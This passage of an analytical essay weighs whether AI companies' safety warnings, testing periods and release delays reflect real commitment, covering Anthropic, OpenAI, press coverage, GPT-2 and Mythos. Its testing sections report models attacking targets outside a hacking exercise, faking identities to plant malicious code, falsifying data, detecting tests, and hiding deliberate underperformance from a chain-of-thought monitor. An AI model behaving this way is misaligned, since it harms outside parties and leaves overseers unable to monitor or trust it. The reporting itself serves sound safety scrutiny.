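The belief rested largely on conversations. Gwern wrote that he came away with this understanding after discussing the subject with Amodei in late October 2022. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the same impression. There was less evidence in writing. Anthropic wrote in a line of a company post that it did not wish to advance the rate of progress in AI capabilities, and it stated in March 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The first two generations of Claude were consistent with the belief, since GPT-4 was stronger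 than either.

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as an advance on the frontier. People who had believed in the policy accused the company of breaking its word. Some employees replied that the policy had never been an explicit commitment, and was perhaps only a priority in the early years. A sympathetic commentator argued that critics were treating a loose statement of intent as a firm promise. Others answered that several people don't independently form the same mistaken impression over several years when that impression happens to help the company, and that Anthropic should at least have explained what had changed.

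The evidence for a promise is weak, because nobody has produced a published policy that set the limit. The evidence that Anthropic's leaders gave important supporters a false impression is stronger. Either way, the supposed commitment did not meet the requirements of Qi's game, because no text defined a breach and no penalty followed. It would also have become more expensive to keep as Anthropic's business grew, because a company that always sells the second-best model loses the customers who want the best.

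### Releases in November 2025 and November 2026

Four leading companies released models within twelve days in November 2025, according to the dates Qi gives.

| Model | Company | Release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | From 12 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 17 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 |

The game, solved correctly, predicts that rivals release at different times. Qi mistakenly has it predicting that they release together, and so takes this cluster as confirmation. Companies may still be reacting to one another in ways the game leaves out. Qi reports that in December 2025 Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI after Gemini 3 passed ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources from other planned products to speed up the response.

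A year later the releases had bunched again. On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, Zvi, who writes the thezvi blog, listed five new models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Neon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Fable three points above Astra on its index, and Astra one point above Neon. Fable and Astra tied on another index. Askell and colleagues worried about leaders being this close.

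When leads are this small, a company that delays a release by a few weeks can lose first place, so the delay is better evidence of commitment than it would be in a slower industry. Frequent releases also make timing a poor guide to motive, because almost any safety announcement will fall near a launch. Amodei's November essay came soon after both the listing and the launch of Fable 5.2, which a sceptic may see as a publicity plan. Showing that companies time their announcements would require comparing many announcements with many launch dates.

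### Rivals as a reason for speed

Companies often explain their own pace by pointing to their competitors. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the others carried on, according to Qi, who gives no source for the remark. Tan's game supports his claim, and Fudenberg and Koh's shows when it could be wrong. But the argument also implies that the company would slow down if its rivals did, which an outsider can check.

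Amodei moved towards that position in September, when he called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

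Zvi wants Amodei to answer a harder question, which he credits to the blogger Scott Alexander: would an indefinite pause be desirable if every relevant party joined it? In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns rivals, so by his own account competition explains only part of Anthropic's pace.

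It also matters which company is asking for a slowdown. In September Anthropic was ahead and had just had two profitable quarters in a row, as Karpf notes, and a slowdown that froze every company in place would suit such a company well. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, though, the company that is behind keeps going at full speed, while the leader eventually stops and waits for its rival or for safety research to catch up. A leader that followed this strategy would give up its lead, and Anthropic's training delay gives up some of its own.

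### The race to the top

Amodei's answer to the race over release dates is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic is supposed to compete for recruits, publish safety techniques that others can adopt, and report on risks in enough detail to improve public oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that this means building safe AI before others build unsafe AI. In Askell and colleagues' terms, the race to the top would raise the rewards of care and lower those of carelessness.

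He concedes the main difficulty, which is that a leading company can pull the others upwards with more force but also accelerates the field by being ahead. He adds in a footnote that the strategy still works from behind, though less powerfully. Zvi bases his objection to the strategy on these two admissions, and he also considers Anthropic's standard of safety, the supposed top, "woefully inadequate". Someone who thinks that standard is nearly good enough can accept some acceleration in order to spread it, but if Zvi is right, the strategy speeds up the race and brings too little safety in return. Neither man measures how much being first adds to a company's influence or to the speed of the field.

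Leading by example probably works better for some safety practices than for others. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI then made the same promise. Matching it was inconvenient and cost OpenAI some money, but refusing would have looked bad. Rivals have less reason to copy a delayed release, because they can gain customers while the careful company waits.

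## Do faster releases mean less testing and weaker safety reports?

A company in a hurry can cut its testing without outsiders noticing, because customers see the launch date but not when testing began. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testing. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff or outside testers who had "just days" to examine new models instead of the usual several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) relayed that they also had fewer resources and less time to reduce the risks they found.

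The sources compared this with GPT-4, which testers had examined for six months before its release in 2023. One source told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. The model now getting days of testing was o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," said a person then testing for OpenAI, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*.

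The sources also complained about which models OpenAI tested. OpenAI had promised to check for misuse by fine-tuning its models, which here means training them further in a subject such as biology to see how much they could help a determined attacker. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the company had done this only with older and weaker models. It had also run safety tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved during development, and then released a later version. A former technical employee called that bad practice.

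OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the dates, replying that automation had made its tests faster and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released. It added that no common standard required fine-tuning. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

One outside tester made a similar complaint on the record. METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do on their own, published its results for o3 on 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. It had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with only simple software for letting the model act, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. Hurried tests tend to underestimate what a model can do, because testers who stop early are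 more likely to miss abilities than to report ones the model lacks.

The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI also used GPT-4's six months to train the model to behave better, so testing did not fill the whole period. With o3, OpenAI showed an early version in December 2024, almost four months before the release, and invited safety researchers to apply for access. The GPT-4 figure may therefore cover everything between a working model and its launch, while the o3 figure covers only the last version. The comparison could be unfair even if the eight sources are right about their own deadlines.

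### Testing times in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with a near-final version. For two of those days it could run tests in bulk and read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out before answering. The card also reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had limited time and did not finish testing how well people could monitor Astra while it carried out tasks by itself.

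Seventeen months after the Financial Times story, at least one outside tester still had only days to test a model that OpenAI considered much more dangerous than o3.

OpenAI itself tested on a much larger scale, using other models to search automatically for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules. One part of that search took about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, not counting the computing that the attacking models used. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 hacking challenges based on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.

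These figures suggest that the total amount of testing has grown since GPT-4, while some outside testers still get only a small share of the time. This makes OpenAI's 2025 defence more plausible, at least for automated tests.

### Why days are a poor measure

A thousand chips would get through 200,000 hours of computing in a little over eight days. That may seem rushed, but it allows far more attempts than a human team could type in six months. However, an automated search for jailbreaks finds only jailbreaks. AISI found a different problem by designing a new test, based on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software. It gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated setting where someone seemed to have left the internet connection on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some runs, it first created fake identities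 and made honest contributions to a software project so that the project's developers would trust its malicious code. When AISI's instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs.

The number of testers matters as much as the number of days. Ten people working for six weeks and sixty people working for one week both put in 300 working days. The sixty may still find less, because a tester often needs a few days to think about an odd result and design a better test. The GPT-4 tester's remark about the second month fits this pattern.

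Some tests also take a long time to run, however many people a company hires. OpenAI asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser without help from human experts. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. A tester with three days could have run many copies of that experiment in parallel, but would not have had time to learn from the first result and run it again.

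The version tested also matters, because small changes late in training can alter what a model refuses to do. OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final o3, which may be true, but outsiders had no way to check. A company can still use the results of early tests to change the model. Late tests show what customers will get, and they can use questions written after training, which the model cannot have practised. For example, OpenAI wrote two of its tests of whether Astra respects restrictions after the model had been trained. A thorough company would test both early and late, and a single number of days can't show whether it did.

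Most importantly, the calendar doesn't show whether a test result could still stop the release. The extra tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet took less than a week, but according to Amodei they delayed the launch. Six months of tests would matter less if the company had already fixed the launch date. METR published its results for Claude 3.7 on 4 April 2025, several weeks after Anthropic launched the model. Anthropic may have learned of them earlier, so the publication date alone doesn't show whether they could have affected the launch.

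Some of Astra's tests could block its use inside OpenAI. The company introduced these alignment tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. For the public launch, an internal safety group made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders decided. They released Astra despite AISI's finding about attacks outside the exercise. One argument for doing so was that Astra often suspected the setting was simulated and might behave differently in a real one. But AISI noted that, in real incidents, other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking such actions.

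In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo did not accept the lower rate as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. It cited the short testing period and signs in the chain of thought that Astra had recognized it was being tested, which appeared in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at the highest. More time would not have solved the second problem, because a model that behaves well when it detects signs of a test can do so however long the testing lasts.

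An outsider would need the same information about several launches, from GPT-4 onwards, to learn whether faster releases have reduced testing. The table lists what to compare and what OpenAI disclosed about Astra.

| Entry in the record | What it would reveal | What OpenAI disclosed about Astra |
|---|---|---|
| When each tester got access and when it reported | Whether the results came before the decision to launch | Three days of testing for Apollo, "limited" time for AISI |
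| The version tested and every later change | Whether the results apply to the model on sale | Apollo's version was "near-final" |
| Hours of staff time and computing | Whether automation made up for fewer days | About 200,000 chip-hours for part of the jailbreak search |
| Tests planned and tests dropped | What the deadline cost | AISI did not complete one group of tests |
| Results that would stop the launch, and who decides | Whether testing could change anything | Blocking tests before internal use; OpenAI's leaders decide on public release |

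OpenAI's 2025 reply would hold if testing hours and the number of completed tests had risen with each launch while the number of days fell. The eight sources would have the stronger case if testers had dropped more of their planned tests or had reported after managers set the release date. Outside testers could publish some of these facts, but their contracts may prevent it. METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

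### Late and missing reports

Two leading companies also fell behind with their safety reports in the spring when the Financial Times story broke. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a shorter document similar to a system card, about three weeks later. Google had called the release "experimental", although the public was already using the model. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a commitment to openness it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before.

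OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. The following month, the company launched a web page for its safety test results and promised to update it regularly.

xAI was slower. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card on 20 August, six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised it in public.

Haste doesn't explain all of this. OpenAI released o3 with a system card two days after it released GPT-4.1 without one, so it evidently could produce a report that week and chose which model should have one. Google relied on the label "experimental" and OpenAI on "not frontier", and each company chose the label for its own model. A voluntary promise to publish reports gives little assurance if a company can exempt a model by choosing its label.

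A late report also doesn't show when the company tested the model. The company may have finished its tests before launch and been slow to write them up, which is a failure of communication, or it may have tested the model after people were already using it, which is far worse. Readers can't tell which happened unless the company dates each test.

Criticism seems to have had some effect. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 is dated 17 November 2025, the day the company released the model. However, publishing on time took xAI little effort, and it doesn't ensure that a card is good.

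### Complete, long or informative?

In *AI Transparency Atlas* (December 2025), Mamirov, Azmain and Wang tried to measure how much developers disclose. They first read the documents for five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model, and this variety makes it hard to compare different companies' cards. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, while about 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

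The three researchers then drew up a list of what a developer ought to disclose, based on the European Union's AI Act and an earlier index from Stanford University. They weighted the items to add up to 100 points. Safety evaluation counts for 25 points and critical risks, such as help with weapons or hacking, for 20. The whole exercise covered 50 models and cost less than $3. For each model, a program searched the web for documents on every item, and three language models then classified the item by majority vote as detailed, merely mentioned or absent.

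xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. The largest losses came from deception, at 148 points across all the models, followed by hallucinations (confident false statements) at 124 and child safety at 116. Each of these items is worth four points per model, so 50 models could lose 200 points on each. Developers as a group therefore lost about three-quarters of the points available for reporting whether their models deceive people.

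These scores measure how complete the documents are, not whether they are accurate. xAI reached about 80% within months of launching Grok 4 without a card. The scheme has no item for how long testers had. It gives a developer one point for reporting the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model, the same as for naming the organisation that made the model. The scoring rules are also unclear in places, since Mamirov and colleagues mention 23 items but list 36. They don't report checking the language models' verdicts against those of human judges.

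A more basic problem is that a detailed account of a test the model passed scores as high as a detailed account of one it failed. Mamirov and colleagues acknowledge that developers might write to raise their scores, but expect comparisons between companies to expose selective disclosure. Comparisons may do that when one company reports a weakness that its rivals don't mention, but they won't if all the companies leave out the same thing.

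Length is an even worse guide to a safety report's quality. OpenAI's card for Astra has more than 70 figures, and Astra does better than GPT-5.6 Sol in most comparisons. A reader could skip many of the figures without changing any decision. The most useful part is a section on monitoring, where OpenAI reports that its model has become harder to supervise.

OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by having another model read the chain of thought. This works only if the chain of thought reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI tested how well Astra can control its chain of thought by giving it arbitrary instructions, such as to alternate capital and small letters or to think about something other than the question. In passages of medium length, Astra followed the instructions 61% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16% and the older GPT-5.5 less than 2%. When asked to identify an official while thinking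 about something else, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk in its chain of thought and still answered correctly.

OpenAI then told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, and to hide it. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time, but it caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong. The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice caught almost none of the deliberate failures by either model. OpenAI wrote that if Astra seriously tried to do this, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

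This passage is informative because it is specific and weakens OpenAI's own case for the launch. OpenAI justified releasing a model that is harder to monitor by citing alignment tests in which Astra behaved better than its predecessor. But good results in such tests are harder to trust when the model can hide its intentions and often suspects that it is being tested. OpenAI reported, however, that Astra hid its poor performance only when told to, and that in a separate sabotage test, a specialised monitor that could also see the model's actions caught nearly every attempt. It also found no sign that Astra could conceal long and complicated reasoning. Whether the release was prudent depends largely on how convincing these findings are, which readers can debate only because OpenAI published the figures.

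OpenAI's disclosure of a drop in monitorability is harder to dismiss as advertising than a warning about how powerful a model is, because few customers would buy a model for being difficult to supervise. OpenAI also included the drop in the short summary it posted on launch day, *Safety overview* (2026), as the fifth of seven points. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* treats the safety disclosures as more consequential than the model's gains in intelligence.

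OpenAI added some of the caution only after the launch, though. Six days later, it revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. The alignment paragraph in the launch-day summary reports Astra's improvement without that warning. OpenAI also corrected health scores that had come from a badly configured test, and listed these changes by date at the top of the card. Correcting a report in public is better than leaving it wrong, but journalists and customers form their first impressions from the launch-day version.

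### Laws that require publication

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and state how far outside evaluators took part. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a threshold that the leading models pass easily. Before the Act took effect, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had complained, "There's no law saying they have to tell the public," in remarks that City AM reprinted in April 2025.

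The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained using more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce serious risks and to document what they did, but much of that documentation goes to regulators rather than the public.

The most popular open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give some idea of what developers publish when the law requires less, since many of these models fall below the legal thresholds. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. All but two had a model card, but about a quarter of the 500 had no safety-specific information. Where there was some, it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested the model. More popular models did not have fuller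 documentation, so demand from users apparently does little to improve these reports. How much a card covered depended mainly on who had made the model.

Publishing a model card was voluntary when xAI released Grok 4 without one in July 2025, so the omission was evidence about the company's priorities. The law now requires frontier developers to publish a card, so one published on time in 2026 shows mainly that a company obeys the law. It no longer distinguishes companies that would have published willingly from those that would not, although a company can be penalized for false statements in it.

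Evidence of willingness has to come from what a company discloses beyond the legal minimum. The California law requires companies to disclose whether outsiders took part in the assessment, but not how many days they had, which version they tested or what they left unfinished. OpenAI could probably have complied without revealing that Apollo had three days.

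## How does press coverage shape the reputation for safety?

Few people read system cards. Most learn about a new model from a headline and a few paragraphs that a reporter wrote on launch day with the company's own documents at hand. Later corrections, such as those OpenAI made to the GPT-6 Astra card, come too late to appear in these stories.

### How a company's account reaches readers

At a launch the company is often the only organisation that has used the model for long, so reporters depend on it for facts and quotations. Reporters relied on industry long before ChatGPT. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 Reuters Institute study, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Rasmus Nielsen writes in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that nearly 60% of the articles were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and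 that a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Articles that rely on company sources also tend to be friendlier. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, analysed 208 articles on AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, 71% focused mainly on benefits, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap must come from the choice of subject, because reporters call the maker when they write about a new product and a lawyer when they write about a wrongful arrest. Reporters also add their own criticism. In the New York Times, 38% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake were still mainly negative, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

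Warnings about safety don't fit on this scale. A story about a company that has built something too dangerous to sell is negative about AI but makes the company look good, and its only source may be the company's press release.

Leaks from staff are one corrective, as when eight people told the Financial Times about OpenAI's shortened tests. Of the 32 articles Vicsek and colleagues found that quoted former employees, 56% were mainly negative. But a company's leaders can also give a reporter an exclusive. In August 2026 OpenAI told Axios first that it was slowing the release of Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. The company chooses the outlet and the day for such an exclusive, and readers can easily mistake it for something a reporter uncovered.

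The headline of that article presented two safety decisions as a contest. OpenAI had paused some work on its models days after Anthropic published a 186-page report, which argued that Anthropic did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in the report. "Blinks" makes OpenAI's pause sound like a defeat, although the article also reports that Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, thought it was a positive sign. Further down, Axios notes that both companies were giving models to selected partners first or slowing some releases, and that "neither is stopping". The companies actually disagreed about whether their models were safe enough to keep developing, and the headline told readers nothing about that.

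In a case study of the New York Times, Barakat found that the newspaper similarly tends to cast AI stories, including the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, as hero against villain. Such stories can raise a company's reputation for safety by lowering its rival's, even if the company's own practices haven't changed.

Headlines also leave out conditions. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report proposing that leading laboratories slow down or pause together, provided that well-funded laboratories in several countries did the same and could verify one another's compliance. Fudan University titled its analysis *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* The analysis sets out the conditions but treats Anthropic's launch of a new model five days later as inconsistent with the call. The launch was consistent with it, because nobody had met the conditions.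 When a headline omits the conditions, readers can credit a company with a promise it never made and later blame it for breaking that promise. Tech Trenches makes the better criticism that a company never has to keep a pledge with such conditions, since at least one rival will always refuse.

### What researchers have counted

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of news articles about AI that used language of danger, risk or warning rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% after it. References to "AI risks" with no indication of what the risks were also became more common. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports that North American coverage stresses cautionary values more than coverage elsewhere, but that much of the difference disappears after adjusting for tone, because North American news is more negative in general.

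Existential threats, the danger that AI companies' chief executives write about most, get a small share of press attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted news from 27 countries by type of risk. Societal risks got the most coverage in every region, while existential threats had their highest share, 9.0%, in European and Middle Eastern coverage.

None of these three studies measured what the coverage did to any company's reputation. The media-monitoring firm CARMA came closer with *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* (2026), which examined 12,000 articles from 500 outlets in 2025. It found that OpenAI had 22% of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4%, and that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not brought it much more positive coverage than its rivals got.

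This had changed six months later. Among 6,006 articles from January to June 2026, Anthropic's share was 17%, second only to OpenAI's 21%. In *Perceptions of AI*, CARMA's report on that half-year, Sanchis (2026) attributes the change to the company's clashes with the American government. Anthropic had talked about safety for years, she argues, but the message took hold only when the company acted on it and suffered some harm as a result.

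The count can't establish that, though it would fit signalling theory. Anthropic also restricted Mythos Preview, raised $65 billion and called for a conditional pause in those six months, and any of these could have put it in the news. A share of coverage measures attention, not what readers believed about the company's willingness to make sacrifices. CARMA also advises companies on their communications, so the conclusion that conduct builds reputation suits its business.

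In CARMA's survey of 6,300 people in 19 countries, chief executives were among the least trusted voices on AI, while almost half of respondents trusted journalists. A warning may therefore persuade more people when a reporter relays it than when the executive gives it directly, even if the reporter hasn't checked it.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model continued any text a user gave it, often for several plausible paragraphs, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. OpenAI published a research paper and a version less than a tenth of that size. It withheld the larger versions because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right.

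OpenAI's announcement cited concerns about malicious uses. The Guardian's headline described a text generator that "may be too dangerous to release", and Wired's left out the "may". OpenAI had let some reporters try the full model in advance, when most researchers could not, and this fed the suspicion that it wanted publicity. Nielsen quotes Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, as having called earlier AI coverage "sensationalised crap", and Lipton titled his blog post on the affair *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. A sceptic could also have suspected a financial motive, since OpenAI set up a profit-making arm less than four weeks after the announcement, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it in July.

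OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November. By then two graduate students had built and published a copy, at an estimated computing cost of about $50,000. In its November assessment, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse but could not know of every threat. In a survey by its research partners, readers rated the credibility of the full model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 they gave the August version. OpenAI also acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

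So the delay prevented little after the summer, and the feared flood of fake text did not arrive in those nine months, but neither fact shows that the fear was insincere. In *Claude Mythos*, Zvi calls GPT-2 harmless but the worry "highly reasonable" at the time, because OpenAI did not know what would happen once everyone had the model. Still, the restriction is weak evidence of commitment. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and lost no sales by waiting, so a company that cared only about attention could have done the same.

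### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

For seven years no major developer withheld another model as too dangerous for the public, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. Then, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release generally, as the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts. Anthropic claimed that the model had found thousands of serious "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, across the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme in which selected organisations would use the model to find and repair such flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

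Calling the model "unreleased" was therefore only roughly accurate, since these organisations had it from the start. The programme later grew to include NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. The lapse counts against the quality of Anthropic's precautions, but a company can sincerely fear its own model and still guard it badly.

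The announcement of Mythos received extensive press coverage. Thomas Friedman told New York Times readers that he was interrupting his thoughts on the war with Iran to write about it. Newport criticised Friedman's column as alarming in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype*. More than a week after the announcement, Scientific American reported that financiers and regulators were still reacting to the decision.

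A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the system card as stating that the decision to restrict the model did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own safety framework. The commenter concluded that the danger was specific to hacking, which the policy was not meant to cover, though one could also conclude that the policy had failed to catch a dangerous model. Either way, Anthropic restricted the model by choice, which is some evidence of willingness.

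### Was Mythos as dangerous as Anthropic claimed?

The next day, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised technical objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He wrote that Anthropic's testers had switched off "sandboxing", which limits what a program can access on a computer, so the model had an easier job than a real attacker would. He also argued that models anyone can download could already do a fair amount of the same work under simplified conditions, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors.

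These points help show how large the advance was, but they do less to show that general release would have been safe, since even a small improvement can matter a great deal if it makes an attack work. The results of the test with downloadable models also depend on how much the simplification helped, because recognising a flaw in a short passage of code that someone has picked out is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

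Outsiders could not settle in April whether Anthropic's claim was true. The best evidence for it was the details of unrepaired flaws, which Anthropic should not have published because they would have helped attackers. Journalists could only repeat the claim or doubt it. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, found the risks credible and thought that giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

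Later events make the general danger harder to dismiss. Astra moved from a weakened browser to the official version, which was roughly the step Marcus had found missing, and four companies disclosed real break-ins that summer. These events don't prove that Mythos Preview could do in April everything Anthropic claimed, but a company that restricted such a model that spring was responding to a real threat.

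Marcus was more generous in a second essay, *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos*, where he credited the company with "admirable restraint". He also repeated a friend's remark that nobody can separate real concern from fear-mongering used as marketing. That is too pessimistic, because even if the two motives can't be told apart inside an executive's head, a company acting on real concern would be expected to make different sacrifices from one using fear as marketing.

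### What the delay cost

According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

An early version of the model went into use inside Anthropic on 24 February, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, hugobowne's notes on the system card. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 15 weeks later and nine weeks after the April announcement. Counting all 15 weeks would overstate the delay, because any company needs some weeks to turn a model into a product. The true delay is 15 weeks minus the time an ordinary launch would have taken, which only Anthropic knows.

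Fable 5 was one of two configurations of a new model, not a wider release of Mythos Preview. Its safeguards blocked high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while trusted partners got the other configuration, Mythos 5, without them. This roughly followed Anthropic's April announcement, which made wider access depend on better safeguards. But in June, when Anthropic widened the programme, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* stated that, to the company's knowledge, no developer yet had safeguards strong and precise enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. Anthropic left the problem of precision unsolved and instead blocked most security work in Fable 5.

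The delay may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it looks. Claw Times, summarising a Guardian article, says that Anthropic was already capping customers' use of Claude and may have lacked the computing power to serve Mythos to millions of people. If so, Anthropic was in the same position as the company in the worked example that had fallen behind. Safety concerns and the shortage could both explain the delay. If Anthropic would have had to ration Mythos anyway, only the part of the delay that outlasted the shortage counts as a sacrifice for safety.

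Another reason to discount Amodei's remark somewhat is that saying Anthropic gave up a lead of several months also implies that it had one. He wrote the remark in the month Anthropic published its prospectus.

### Are warnings a kind of advertising?

Every AI company claims that its model is the best, so the claim does little to distinguish any of them. A company that says it is frightened of its own model gets more attention while describing the same abilities that customers would pay for. Newspapers report the danger as news, which gives the company free publicity. TPI Media Group made this point about Mythos, saying that awe of Anthropic's technology was good for the company's business and for its appeal if it went public. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, written after Anthropic released Fable two months later, expressed sympathy for the cynics who call such statements scare-mongering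 for marketing.

The company also runs little risk of being proved wrong, because it can credit its own precautions if no harm follows and point to its warning if harm does. The fear builds support for laws that a rich company can afford to obey more easily than a new one can, and it creates demand for protection. Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" and, according to Fudan University, compared it to amplifying a risk before selling one's own solution. By October Anthropic was inviting security teams to apply for three tiers of access to its most capable models, with fewer restrictions.

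I find much of this persuasive about why warnings benefit the companies that issue them, but it doesn't follow that the warnings are insincere. Altman's own company slowed Astra's release on similar grounds a few months later. CARMA's figures for 2025 also cast some doubt on how well warnings work as advertising, because the company best known for them got less than a fifth of OpenAI's coverage.

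The argument also rests on timing. Tech Trenches claims that every warning in 2026 "landed next to a product launch or a financing event" and traces the pattern back to GPT-2. These are the three 2026 warnings on its list that were not themselves part of a product announcement or a prospectus.

| Warning from Anthropic in 2026 | Nearest launch or financing event on the list | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| *When AI Builds Itself*, 4 June | Confidential filing to list its shares, 1 June | 3 days |
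| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 12 September | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 10 days |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 30 November | First day of trading, 19 November | 11 days |

Tech Trenches writes that the fear and the fundraising keep falling in the same week, but only the June report fits that description.

### How often would this happen by chance?

Tech Trenches and Fudan University between them name eight such events for Anthropic from 7 April to 30 November 2026. Four were launches, on 7 April, 9 June, 22 September and 9 November. The other four were fundraising steps: a funding round that closed around 25 May, the confidential filing on 1 June, the public prospectus on 26 October and the listing on 19 November.

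The widest gap in the table is 11 days. Of the 238 days in that period, 120, or about half, lie within 11 days of at least one of the eight events. A warning that Anthropic published on a random day would have had about an even chance of falling that close to an event. Three warnings published on random days would all do so about one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

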